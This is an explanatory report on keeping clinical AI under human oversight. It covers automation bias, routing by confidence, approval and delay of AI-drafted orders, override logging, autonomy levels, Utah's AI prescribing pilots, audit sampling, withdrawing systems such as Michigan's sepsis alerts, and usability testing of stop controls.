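The heart-sound trial suggests that forming an independent view is not enough to protect people from a wrong AI recommendation. Independent judgments are still useful for measuring the AI's effect. Because one group answered before seeing the AI's answer, the researchers could tell that people's unaided accuracy had held up while the AI was making their final answers worse. A hospital that never records unaided judgments cannot make this comparison.

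Independent judgment may also help doctors keep their skills, but it takes time. If reading each scan before seeing the AI's result adds two minutes, a radiologist with 60 scans a day needs two more hours. Doing this for a random tenth of scans would add only 12 minutes a day and still build up a baseline of independent readings over several weeks. The software can finish before the radiologist opens the file, as Zeiss wanted, as long as the system hides the result on those scans until the radiologist has entered a reading.

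Experts who disagree with the AI should also not have to settle the matter alone, as participants in the trial did. The system could keep both answers and send the case to a second expert who sees neither. The trial did not test this arrangement, and it would be too expensive to use for every disagreement, so a hospital might reserve it for cases in which a mistake would change the treatment.

### Displaying confidence and routing doubtful cases

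If the software displays how likely each output is to be right, the expert can spend more time on the doubtful ones. Gaube et al. and Schlicker et al. both recommend indicators of uncertainty. These help only while the displayed confidence is accurate. Of 100 outputs marked "95 percent", about five should be wrong. If a new scanner changes the images so that 20 are wrong but the software still displays 95 percent, the expert will give those outputs too little attention. The hospital therefore has to compare the displayed confidence with actual results, and repeat the comparison when the equipment or software changes.

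An overall accuracy figure can also mislead. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the 96 percent accuracy they quoted led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI. Fluent wording from language models might have a similar effect, although *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

Some systems use the software's confidence to decide which cases an expert sees. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) analyses software that looks for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. If the software finds no such cancer and its confidence is high, its output becomes the final diagnosis. It sends all other cases to a radiologist, including those that are probably negative but uncertain.

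Shojaei and colleagues cite a 12.5 percent reduction in radiologists' workload from AI that filters out straightforward negative scans. They argue that requiring an expert to check every output would defeat the purpose of such a system, and that clinicians can become less attentive under productivity pressure anyway.

The weakness of this routing is that no radiologist sees a scan if the software confidently rules out cancer. If the software is wrong, the man goes home with a false negative result. Shojaei and colleagues therefore propose that radiologists read a random sample of the ruled-out scans, that scanner operators flag poor images, and that urologists and pathologists report cancers that turn up later. Any user must also be able to send a ruled-out case to a radiologist, for example when a new test result raises suspicion.

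The article is a legal analysis without performance data, so it does not show that routing is safe. Its argument depends on the software ruling out cancer about as reliably as expert radiologists do. A hospital would need to confirm this reliability on its own scanners and patients before letting the software make final diagnoses.

### Controlling when an output takes effect

When AI prepares orders, a designer can also control how long an expert has to intervene. Requiring approval before execution is the most direct method, and the only one that reliably prevents orders from going out unreviewed. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that human oversight matters most before serious or irreversible actions, rather than as a nominal final check.

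Approval becomes a formality when doctors have too much AI output to review. A doctor with 200 drafted orders and one hour has 18 seconds for each. If 150 of them are low-risk and can go out with later review, the doctor has 72 seconds for each of the other 50. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes a way to decide what needs closer review. Hospitals would divide the work into separate tasks and require closer review when the possible harm is severe or irreversible, when time is short, or when the evidence conflicts. They would not delegate some high-stakes tasks to AI at all.

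A delay is less demanding than approval. The system announces an order, waits perhaps 30 minutes and then sends it unless someone cancels it. If nobody looks, the delayed order goes out, whereas an order that needs approval stays unsent. Not sending the order may be the greater danger when a patient with a severe infection needs an antibiotic within the hour, but it is usually safer when the order is for a strong sedative.

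The argument for delay is based on practical reasoning rather than experiments, and it holds only if someone has a reason to look during the wait. If the notice goes to an inbox that the doctor opens twice a day, a 30-minute delay postpones treatment without adding any oversight. Designers should set the delay according to how quickly staff respond.

Designers can also make the system favor actions that people can undo. It might renew a medicine for 30 days instead of 90, or order a blood test before proposing a new dose. The doctor can then correct a mistake before the patient has taken much of the medicine. However, shorter renewals mean more trips to the pharmacy, and some patients may run out.

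Cancelling an action in the software may not reverse its effect on the patient. A doctor can cancel a prescription in seconds, but if the patient is allergic to the drug, the first tablet can cause harm within minutes. Designers should therefore ask how long the clinical effect remains reversible, and end the period for cancelling orders before that time runs out.

### Recording the reasons for an override

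Frequent overrides, like frequent pauses, can mean that the system needs a permanent change. To help hospitals find such patterns, Shojaei and colleagues suggest using the radiology department's existing software to record the AI's output, whether the user overrode it, and a brief reason. If "image blurred by movement" appears 40 times in a month, the hospital can improve the scans or route blurred ones to a radiologist automatically.

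A badly designed record can discourage overrides. When accepting an output takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, a tired doctor has an incentive to accept. Letting doctors choose from a short list of reasons would keep the extra effort to a second or two. The system could also ask for a reason after a random share of acceptances, so that disagreeing isn't the only choice that creates work.

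Even a complete record of overrides contains only the errors that people noticed. In the children's emergency department, a log of edits would have included the 6 wrong abbreviations that doctors corrected but not the 16 they missed. A falling override rate can mean that the AI has improved or that staff have stopped checking. To tell which, a hospital needs independent evidence, such as biopsy results or a separate reading of a sample of cases.

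### When overriding makes the result worse

Experts also reject correct outputs. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI made only one error and was right 90 percent of the time, but the participants using it were right only 81 percent of the time. They must therefore have replaced more correct answers than wrong ones.

Editing can also make an AI draft slightly less complete. In a South Korean study summarised in JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, six emergency physicians edited AI-drafted discharge notes for 50 patient cases. The edited notes scored higher than notes the physicians had written themselves, but slightly lower for completeness than the unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34 on a five-point scale).

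Experts can also lose accuracy by keeping their own answer when the AI has a better one. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested an AI that detects a severely narrowed heart valve from ultrasound measurements. The AI identified every severe case in the study, whereas cardiologists working alone had misdiagnosed 20.6 percent of them. The researchers had selected the cases, so the misdiagnosis rate may not reflect ordinary practice. With the AI's help, the cardiologists reported faster and agreed with each other more often, but their reporting patterns stayed much the same. Experience gave some protection against wrong advice with the mammograms, but in this study the most experienced doctors were also the least influenced by good advice.

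Overriding the AI improves results only if the errors caught outweigh the correct outputs rejected. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 percent of the AI's errors. The next table shows the number caught in 1,000 cases, and the share of correct outputs the reviewer can wrongly reject before the review does more harm than good.

| AI accuracy | AI errors in 1,000 cases | Errors caught | Break-even share of correct outputs rejected |
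|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 0.6% |

As the AI becomes more accurate, the reviewer has to be more selective about overriding it. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 2 percent of correct outputs can improve a system that is 95 percent accurate but makes one that is 99 percent accurate worse.

The table treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they seldom are. Missing a brain bleed is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary second look. A designer can therefore make cautious overrides easy and risky ones harder. For example, one radiologist could add a warning the software missed, but removing the software's warning would require a second opinion. The radiologist can still override the output either way, as Article 14 requires, and the patient gets some protection from a hasty dismissal. However, if the software raises too many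 false alarms, the second opinions could overwhelm the department.

### Five levels of clinical autonomy

How much authority a system should have is a separate question from how capable it is. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* points out that a highly capable system can have little authority if a clinician must approve each action. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing governance frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should change as autonomy increases.

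Liu and Liu proposed five levels in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (November 2026). The table applies them to a hypothetical system for patients with high blood pressure.

| Level | Name | What the system might do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Display the patient's recent readings |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend a higher dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the prescription, which a doctor must authorise |
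| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Raise the dose within set limits without asking a doctor each time |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage treatment over months and adapt the plan to the patient's response |

Authorisation changes between A1 and A2, and again between A2 and A3. At A1, a doctor who receives advice still has to write the order, which gives them a chance to think about it. At A2, the system prepares actions that a computer can carry out, and the order needs only a click, so Liu and Liu require the doctor's authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. At A3, the system acts without anyone authorising the individual case at the time. Instead, a person sets limits in advance on what the system may do.

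The levels apply to a particular action in a workflow, not to a whole product. The prostate software is at about A3 when its output becomes the final diagnosis and at A1 when it passes a scan to a radiologist with a suggestion. Rating these two paths separately is more useful than giving the product a single label, because they need different safeguards.

Liu and Liu want the hospital to record which delegated actions the system may take and under which conditions, and to support that permission with evidence from the place where the system will operate. If those conditions are not met, the hospital should withhold the action, move the system to a lower autonomy level or suspend it. Liu and Liu also stress that more autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level.

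The boundary between A2 and A3 is harder to apply on a busy ward. The doctor with 18 seconds for each order authorises every case, so the system is formally at A2, but the authorisation is hardly informed and the patient has little more protection in practice than at A3. The proposal is a viewpoint article, and its examples illustrate the classification but do not establish that delegated action is safe. Liu and Liu call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same levels.

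### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah crosses the A2–A3 boundary in stages. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne. Utah had already approved another company's system to renew prescriptions that a clinician had originally decided to issue.

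The one-year pilot covers only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and only mild to moderate acne, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. The app sends severe or complex cases to a doctor. Users must be at least 18. They answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and can message a physician at any time. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the three stages:

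1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

The system is at A2 in the first stage and A3 in the second, even if its code stays the same. Before each move, the company must reach at least 95 percent agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and obtain the state's written approval.

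The agreement target is a reasonable filter. If the physicians' true rate of agreement with the AI's prescriptions were only 90 percent, the system would have about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100 patients. But agreement doesn't guarantee that a prescription is right, because physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may accept some of its mistakes, as the radiologists did with the mammograms. A second physician who sees the same draft may accept them too. The company could check for this by having physicians prescribe for some patients before they see the AI's choice.

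A percentage also counts every disagreement equally, whether about the strength of a cream or a dangerous allergy. In the earlier renewal pilot, the company Doctronic graded disagreements by medical risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. None of the reported cases exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk". About three months after its launch, that pilot was still in its first phase, with a clinician authorising every request. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* lists the pilot's planned stages as 250 patients with review in real time, then 1,000 with review afterwards. Those numbers are larger than Nolla's, which makes sense because the system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions.

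Finding no serious harm in 100 patients is weak evidence of safety, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in the first stage. Nolla therefore depends on acne treatment being low-risk, and the same three stages would offer much less assurance for a more dangerous drug.

### What a sample can find

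In the third stage, most prescriptions go out without any physician ever seeing them, unless the patient reports a problem. Suppose 2 percent of prescriptions contain an error. Each prescription then has a 98 percent chance of being sound, and the probability that a random sample of 50 includes at least one error is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64.

The reviewer therefore has a 36 percent chance of seeing 50 sound prescriptions and concluding that nothing is wrong. The next table gives this probability for other sample sizes and error rates.

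| Share of prescriptions with an error | Sample of 10 | Sample of 50 | Sample of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 53% |

The reviewer also has to recognise the error. If the reviewer recognises 60 percent of errors, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 50 falls from 64 to about 45 percent. If the errors were as hard to spot as the wrong abbreviations, the chance would be about 24 percent. A hospital can estimate the recognition rate beforehand by planting errors in simulations, and choose a larger sample if the rate is low.

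Random sampling works best for catching errors that suddenly become common. If an update raised the error rate from 2 to 10 percent, a sample of 50 would contain about five errors instead of one, and the reviewer would probably notice. For rare but serious errors, it makes more sense to choose cases deliberately, such as patients with allergies or unusual combinations of answers, and add a smaller random sample to find problems nobody anticipated.

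Reviewing prescriptions after patients have received them cannot prevent the first harm, however large the sample. Suppose the app issues 500 prescriptions in a month and a physician reviews a 10 percent sample, or 50 prescriptions, at the end of the month. At an error rate of 2 percent, about ten patients get a wrong prescription, and the sample includes one of them on average. The first error would typically occur around the 50th prescription, on about the third day, so that patient may have used the wrong cream for almost four weeks before the review. Reviewing every case once a week, as in the second stage, shortens the wait to at most seven days, but the patient has still received the treatment by then.

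A week's delay in review may be acceptable for a cream that might irritate the skin if it makes care easier to access, particularly as the patient can stop using the cream and message a physician. But a wrong first prescription for a blood thinner could cause a fatal bleed before the weekly review, so a prescriber should approve that drug before the pharmacy receives the order, even if the AI has made no mistake in its previous 500 cases.

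## Switching off a deployed system across a hospital

A physician can correct a single wrong prescription found in a monthly sample, but if the sample contains several, the hospital has to consider switching the system off for everyone. This is harder than stopping it for one patient, because every patient needs a substitute for it at the same time. Suppose a nurse needs ten minutes an hour per patient to adjust a drug that a closed-loop controller normally adjusts. If the hospital withdraws the controller from a unit with twelve such patients, it needs two extra nurses working full time on the adjustments.

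The hospital may also have reduced staffing while the system was running. If AI that filters out negative scans saves 12.5 percent of radiologists' work and the hospital cuts their hours to match, switching the AI off leaves it needing 14 percent more radiologist hours than it has, because radiologists must read every scan again, and it can't hire them immediately.

Withdrawing a system from 200 patients avoids 200 times as much harm from continuing as withdrawing it from one, but it can cause more than 200 times as much harm from stopping if the same few staff have to cover everyone. The S/C threshold for stopping therefore tends to be higher for a hospital than for a single patient.

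### Michigan's sepsis alerts in 2020

In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model. The model, made by the health records company Epic, estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier, and nurses were reporting that there were too many alerts.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The table compares the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

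| All 24 hospitals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share to about 14 percent. But there were also 410 more alerts a day, so the model was rating more patients as high-risk.

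Many of those patients may really have been in danger, since more than a quarter of people hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. The model may also have become less accurate because its patients had changed, a problem known as dataset shift, but Wong and colleagues did not test its accuracy. They pointed out that even correct alerts could be disruptive when staff were short, and that many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

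The count supports the nurses' complaint about the number of alerts, but it does not show whether the pause helped or harmed patients. The study did not report how quickly Michigan treated sepsis afterwards or how many patients died. A meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, found that alert systems were associated with a 19 percent lower risk of death. If Michigan's alerts had worked that well, pausing them could have led to more deaths. But hospitals often improve sepsis care in other ways when they introduce alerts, which may explain some of the lower risk, and nurses overwhelmed by alerts may not respond to them as the nurses in those studies did. Michigan had to decide without knowing how much harm either stopping or continuing the alerts would do, and most hospitals in its position would too.

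Simply tracking the share of patients with an alert could have led to an earlier investigation. Across the 24 hospitals, that share reached 15 percent in the second week after the first case. A rule to investigate whenever the share exceeded one and a half times its usual level would have triggered an investigation then, at least a week before Michigan acted. Michigan's own figures may have differed from the average, however.

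Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays. The model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 in four health systems, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most alerts were still false alarms, and the study recommended silencing some of them.

Muting a system's alerts can do more damage than it appears to. When *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled muting alerts for a time after each one, the sepsis model's performance score fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an alert too early, and muting then hides the alert that comes when they need treatment. These results come from one regional health system that had not adjusted the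 model to its own patients. Still, staff at a hospital that mutes alerts this way may believe they have a working sepsis warning when they have almost none, whereas after an announced pause they at least know they have to look for sepsis themselves.

### Whether doctors can still work without the AI

A hospital that switches off an AI system depends on its staff still being able to work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find polyps (growths in the bowel). It compares colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with those performed without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

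Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). That is about one fewer patient with a detected adenoma for every 17 examinations.

The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But this was an observational study, and no comparable group of doctors carried on without AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have fallen for seasonal or other reasons. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the association remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can account only for differences the researchers measured. Reiss notes in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*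 that once the centres had the AI, they chose at random which colonoscopies would use it. This prevented doctors from saving difficult patients for one method, but it did not make patients seen before the AI was introduced comparable to those seen afterwards.

Workload is another possible cause. Venet Osmani, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those 734 examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. This suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed, though the doctors may instead have lost so much skill that the AI only partly made up for it.

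A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
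| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly before and after AI use. This is reassuring but does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the fall seen in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

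The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. But the last phase of their study lasted months, so it could have missed a drop in skill in the first days after withdrawal, when a hospital is most vulnerable.

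Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster, while those who found few did not change significantly. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. But over three years, ordinary experience could have made up for any skill lost through using AI.

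The evidence is too mixed to say how much skill doctors lose, if any. For a hospital planning to withdraw a system, the cautious assumption is that doctors will have temporarily lost some skill. Longer appointments or a second observer for the first few weeks would be an inexpensive remedy.

### Twelve deployments with no reported oversight

A hospital will notice a drop in a system's detection rate or a flood of alerts only if someone keeps checking after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) summarises a review of clinical AI deployments across 12 studies. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

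Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes further than the finding. Researchers often write about a deployment soon after launch, when there is little oversight to describe yet, and they may leave out committees and meetings because the article is about accuracy. Clinicians may also oversee a system informally, for example by phoning the IT department about bad alerts. Yesil doesn't name the review, so readers can't easily check how it selected studies or defined formal oversight.

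At least one health system has described such a mechanism. UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, has a subcommittee for each AI application, according to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022). The subcommittees include clinicians and keep meeting after launch to monitor performance.

The finding is still a good reason for a hospital to check its own arrangements. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026), which discusses the Epic model as one of four cases, argues that hospitals and others do not always make clear who is responsible for monitoring and correcting clinical AI. A manager can ask who is responsible for each system, when that person last reviewed its results, and what changed after a clinician last complained. If nobody can answer, the hospital probably has no working oversight, even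 if it has a written policy.

### Deciding to withdraw a system

A planned withdrawal is easiest when a substitute is already in place. UW Health had a model that predicted busy days in one emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the department increased its daily staffing and no longer needed the prediction. Liao and colleagues call this a retirement and distinguish it from removing a system because of errors or poor performance. The distinction helps with planning because a retirement can wait until staff are ready, while a dangerous error may force the hospital to act the same day.

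The hospital should write down in advance what would trigger a withdrawal. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* suggests criteria such as more false alarms, important missed cases, or a marked change in data quality or in how the software behaves. Research has not settled which measurements should trigger action, according to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, so each hospital has to set its own limits. The hospital should also accept staff reports as a trigger, since nurses' complaints led Michigan to act.

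Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, a deployer with reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, will have to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The provision does not mention a substitute, so a hospital without one could have to choose between breaking the law and leaving patients without treatment. The omnibus postponed this duty for medical devices to August 2028, along with Article 14. Hospitals need the extra time. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 26 percent of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

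The people on duty also need the authority to act. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends a named steward for each model and a board of clinical, IT and safety leaders, with a plan that escalates from pausing the model to recalibrating it and finally retiring it. If only a board that meets monthly can order a pause, a fault will run for about two weeks on average before the board discusses it. A safer rule lets the senior clinician on duty pause the system at any hour but requires the board's approval to restart it. If losing the system would endanger patients, the clinician should confirm that the substitute is ready before pausing it.

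A hospital needs a list of the AI components that vendors have built into larger products, and of who can disable each one, because it can't withdraw a system it doesn't know about. UW Health acknowledges that its committee may miss such components.

### The first day without the system

Suppose a hospital uses prostate scan software that issues a final negative result to 40 men a week without a radiologist reading their scans. An audit finds that the software has been missing cancers since a scanner upgrade three weeks ago, and the clinical lead switches it off. Stopping new results is not enough, because 120 men already have a negative result that may be wrong.

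| Scan | What staff do |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the software | Send it to a radiologist |
| Analysed, but with no result released | Hold the result and send the scan to a radiologist |
| Negative result released since the upgrade | Have a radiologist reread it and contact the patient if the result changes |
| Already with a radiologist | Continue without relying on the software's markings |

At ten minutes a scan, rereading the 120 released results takes 20 hours. Reading the new scans that the software would have ruled out adds almost seven hours a week. The hospital therefore needs to know in advance which radiologists could work extra hours, or which other hospital could read some of the scans. If there are not enough radiologists, they should start with the scans of the men at highest risk, such as those with worrying blood test results.

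If the upgrade affected only one of four equally busy scanners, the hospital could withdraw the software from that scanner and reread about 30 scans instead of 120. Overall accuracy can hide this kind of fault. Suppose the software's accuracy drops to 75 percent on a scanner that produces 5 percent of the scans but stays at 95 percent on all the others. Its overall accuracy is still 94 percent. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that overall accuracy can also hide poor performance at a single hospital or in one patient group.

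A partial withdrawal is safe only if the hospital knows which scanners and patients the fault affects. In an emergency, it makes sense to stop the software on every scanner where the fault is plausible, then restore it on the unaffected ones after checking them. The computer system should enforce the limits, because staff will forget which patients are excluded. If the excluded patients have to wait longer for a radiologist, the hospital also has to add reading time for them.

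Every shift needs to know that the system is off. An email sent in the afternoon may not reach the night nurses, who could take a lack of sepsis alerts to mean that nobody has sepsis. A notice on the screen where the alerts normally appear is more reliable. It should give the time the alerts stopped and the checks to do instead. For a planned withdrawal, the hospital can give several weeks' notice and run the replacement alongside the AI before switching the AI off.

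Hospitals already prepare for failures of their electronic records, for example with paper forms and read-only copies of patient data. Staff can rely on the same phone lists and on-call managers when they withdraw an AI system, but a paper form cannot replace a sepsis prediction or a radiologist's time. The substitute may also be needed for months, too long for a plan that depends on radiologists staying late. After a ransomware attack in May 2021, Ireland's public health service shut down its IT systems nationwide and staff went back to pen and paper, with full recovery taking about four months.

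### Practising without AI

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment. Regular sessions without AI would keep staff in practice and show the hospital how they perform. But to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in performance as large as the Polish one, a department needs about 820 unassisted colonoscopies before it introduces the AI and another 820 afterwards. Few doctors could collect that many on their own, so the department has to pool its doctors' results.

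This practice may harm some patients. AI raised the share of examinations in which the inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a sizeable polyp by 7.6 percentage points. On a day without it, they would therefore find such a polyp in about one fewer patient for every 13 examinations. Experienced doctors showed no such benefit, so their patients would lose little. For trainees, a hospital could use recorded examinations, which put no patient at risk but do not test how well a doctor handles the instrument.

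### Conditions for switching it back on

Before the prostate software returns to use, the hospital should know why it failed and have evidence that the repair works on the upgraded scanner. The hospital can test the software on new scans with its results hidden while radiologists make every diagnosis. If the software misses none of 60 confirmed cancers, its true miss rate could still be almost 5 percent. A hospital that diagnoses 20 prostate cancers a month would need three months to collect that many. Testing on stored scans from the upgraded scanner could shorten the wait.

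The board should then record which version it has approved, for which patients and scanners, and what would make it withdraw the software again. The extra radiologists should stay for the first few weeks in case the fault returns.

The hospital should also measure how patients did while the system was off. For a sepsis model, it should record how quickly patients received antibiotics and how many died, then compare the results with those from the months before the shutdown, allowing for changes in the patients. If patients did just as well without the model, the hospital may not need to switch it back on.

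## Testing whether people can stop and override the system

An engineer can press a pump's stop button a thousand times and confirm that it stops the pump each time. This shows that the button works, but not that a tired nurse with three patients will realise the pump needs stopping, find the button and press it in time.

The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) gives hypothetical examples of how such controls fail. Users in the next room do not hear an alarm because it is too quiet, or too high-pitched for some of them. One user tries to pause an alarm but switches it off permanently, and another ignores a real overheating warning after repeated false ones.

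According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. Testing the control with a rested volunteer who has nothing else to do and expects a fault would therefore make it look safer than it is.

### Checklists and empirical tests

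*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking whether a system meets Article 14 of the AI Act. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, researchers observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs, override them correctly and interrupt the system when necessary.

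A checklist takes few resources, but a device can pass it even if its users never press the stop button. An empirical test measures whether oversight works, but it requires specialists in user studies, and its results may not apply in other settings. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by adding an empirical test when the checklist result is not clear enough.

For medical devices, that trigger is too weak. The question "Is there a stop button?" has a clear answer even if nobody can find the button in an emergency. The severity of the possible harm would be a better trigger. A checklist might be enough for software that sorts routine letters, but an infusion system should always be tested with users.

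Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can argue afterwards that it was the best possible. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Stop functions are easier to judge than most forms of oversight, because the time before harm occurs sets a limit to test against. The manufacturer still has to decide what share of users must stop the system within that limit, and should do so before seeing any results.

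### What the FDA recommends for closed-loop devices

Some manufacturers rely on the user to recognise a dangerous situation and intervene. In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA asks them for human factors results showing that this reliance adequately controls the risk. If a fallback mode requires users to respond, the manufacturer should verify that they can.

Most of this testing uses simulation, since it would be unethical to disconnect a patient's blood pressure drug to test whether staff notice. A manufacturer can connect the real device to a computer model of a patient, so that the simulated blood pressure responds when a nurse changes the dose. But the FDA cautions that people's errors with automation are not always predictable, and that some tests may have to be done during actual use. It also recommends recording in clinical studies how users respond to faults and fallbacks.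 Testers should use scenarios and follow-up surveys to check for complacency and automation bias, and should give participants the same kind of training as real users.

The FDA's general guidance of 2016 adds several conditions:

- Each distinct group of users should have at least 15 participants, who should not normally be the manufacturer's employees.
- The test should use the final design and include every task in which an error could cause serious harm, even if the situation is rare.
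- Participants should not think aloud, because people do not do so in normal use.
- Some time should pass between training and testing, from an hour to a day or more, because people forget what they have learned.

If participants fail and the manufacturer responds with better instructions or more training, it has to provide data showing that the change works. The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026 but did not fundamentally change its expectations for these tests, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

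Separate FDA guidance from May 2026 covers which results a manufacturer should submit. For a modified device, one question is whether the change affects the user interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling (Lenz, 2026, *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*). An update that changes only the algorithm may therefore need only a brief summary, even though it can make the overseer's job harder. If the old controller failed with wild swings in dose and the new one fails by drifting slowly, users have to detect a subtler fault on the same screen. A careful manufacturer would repeat the relevant tests even if the FDA needed only a summary.

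### A test plan for a blood pressure controller

Suppose a manufacturer wants to test a device that adjusts the dose of a drug to maintain the blood pressure of intensive care patients. It recruits 15 experienced nurses and 15 recently qualified ones from several hospitals. Each nurse looks after three simulated patients while answering phone calls and preparing medicines. The nurses know they are in a test, but not which scenarios they will get or when.

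| Scenario | What happens | What the nurse should do |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious fault | The pump's motor fails and an alarm sounds | Start a replacement pump |
| Subtle fault | The sensor drifts and reads too low, so the device gives too much drug, without an alarm | Check with an arm cuff, switch off automatic control and correct the dose |
| False alarm | The monitor shows dangerously low pressure, but the patient is awake and talking | Check the patient and the sensor before changing the dose |
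| Lost connection | The controller loses the monitor's signal and falls back to a fixed dose | Notice the new mode and adjust the dose by hand if necessary |
| Handover at night | The connection fails just before a colleague takes over | Tell the colleague, who confirms the mode and takes over dosing |
| Resumption | The signal returns after the nurse has changed the dose | Confirm the reading, enter the manual dose and restart automatic control |
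| No fault | Nothing goes wrong for two hours | Leave the device running |

The false alarm resembles a scenario in *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*. In that simulation, nursing staff cared for three patients in separate rooms while a simulated attacker made the monitors falsely show critically low blood pressure.

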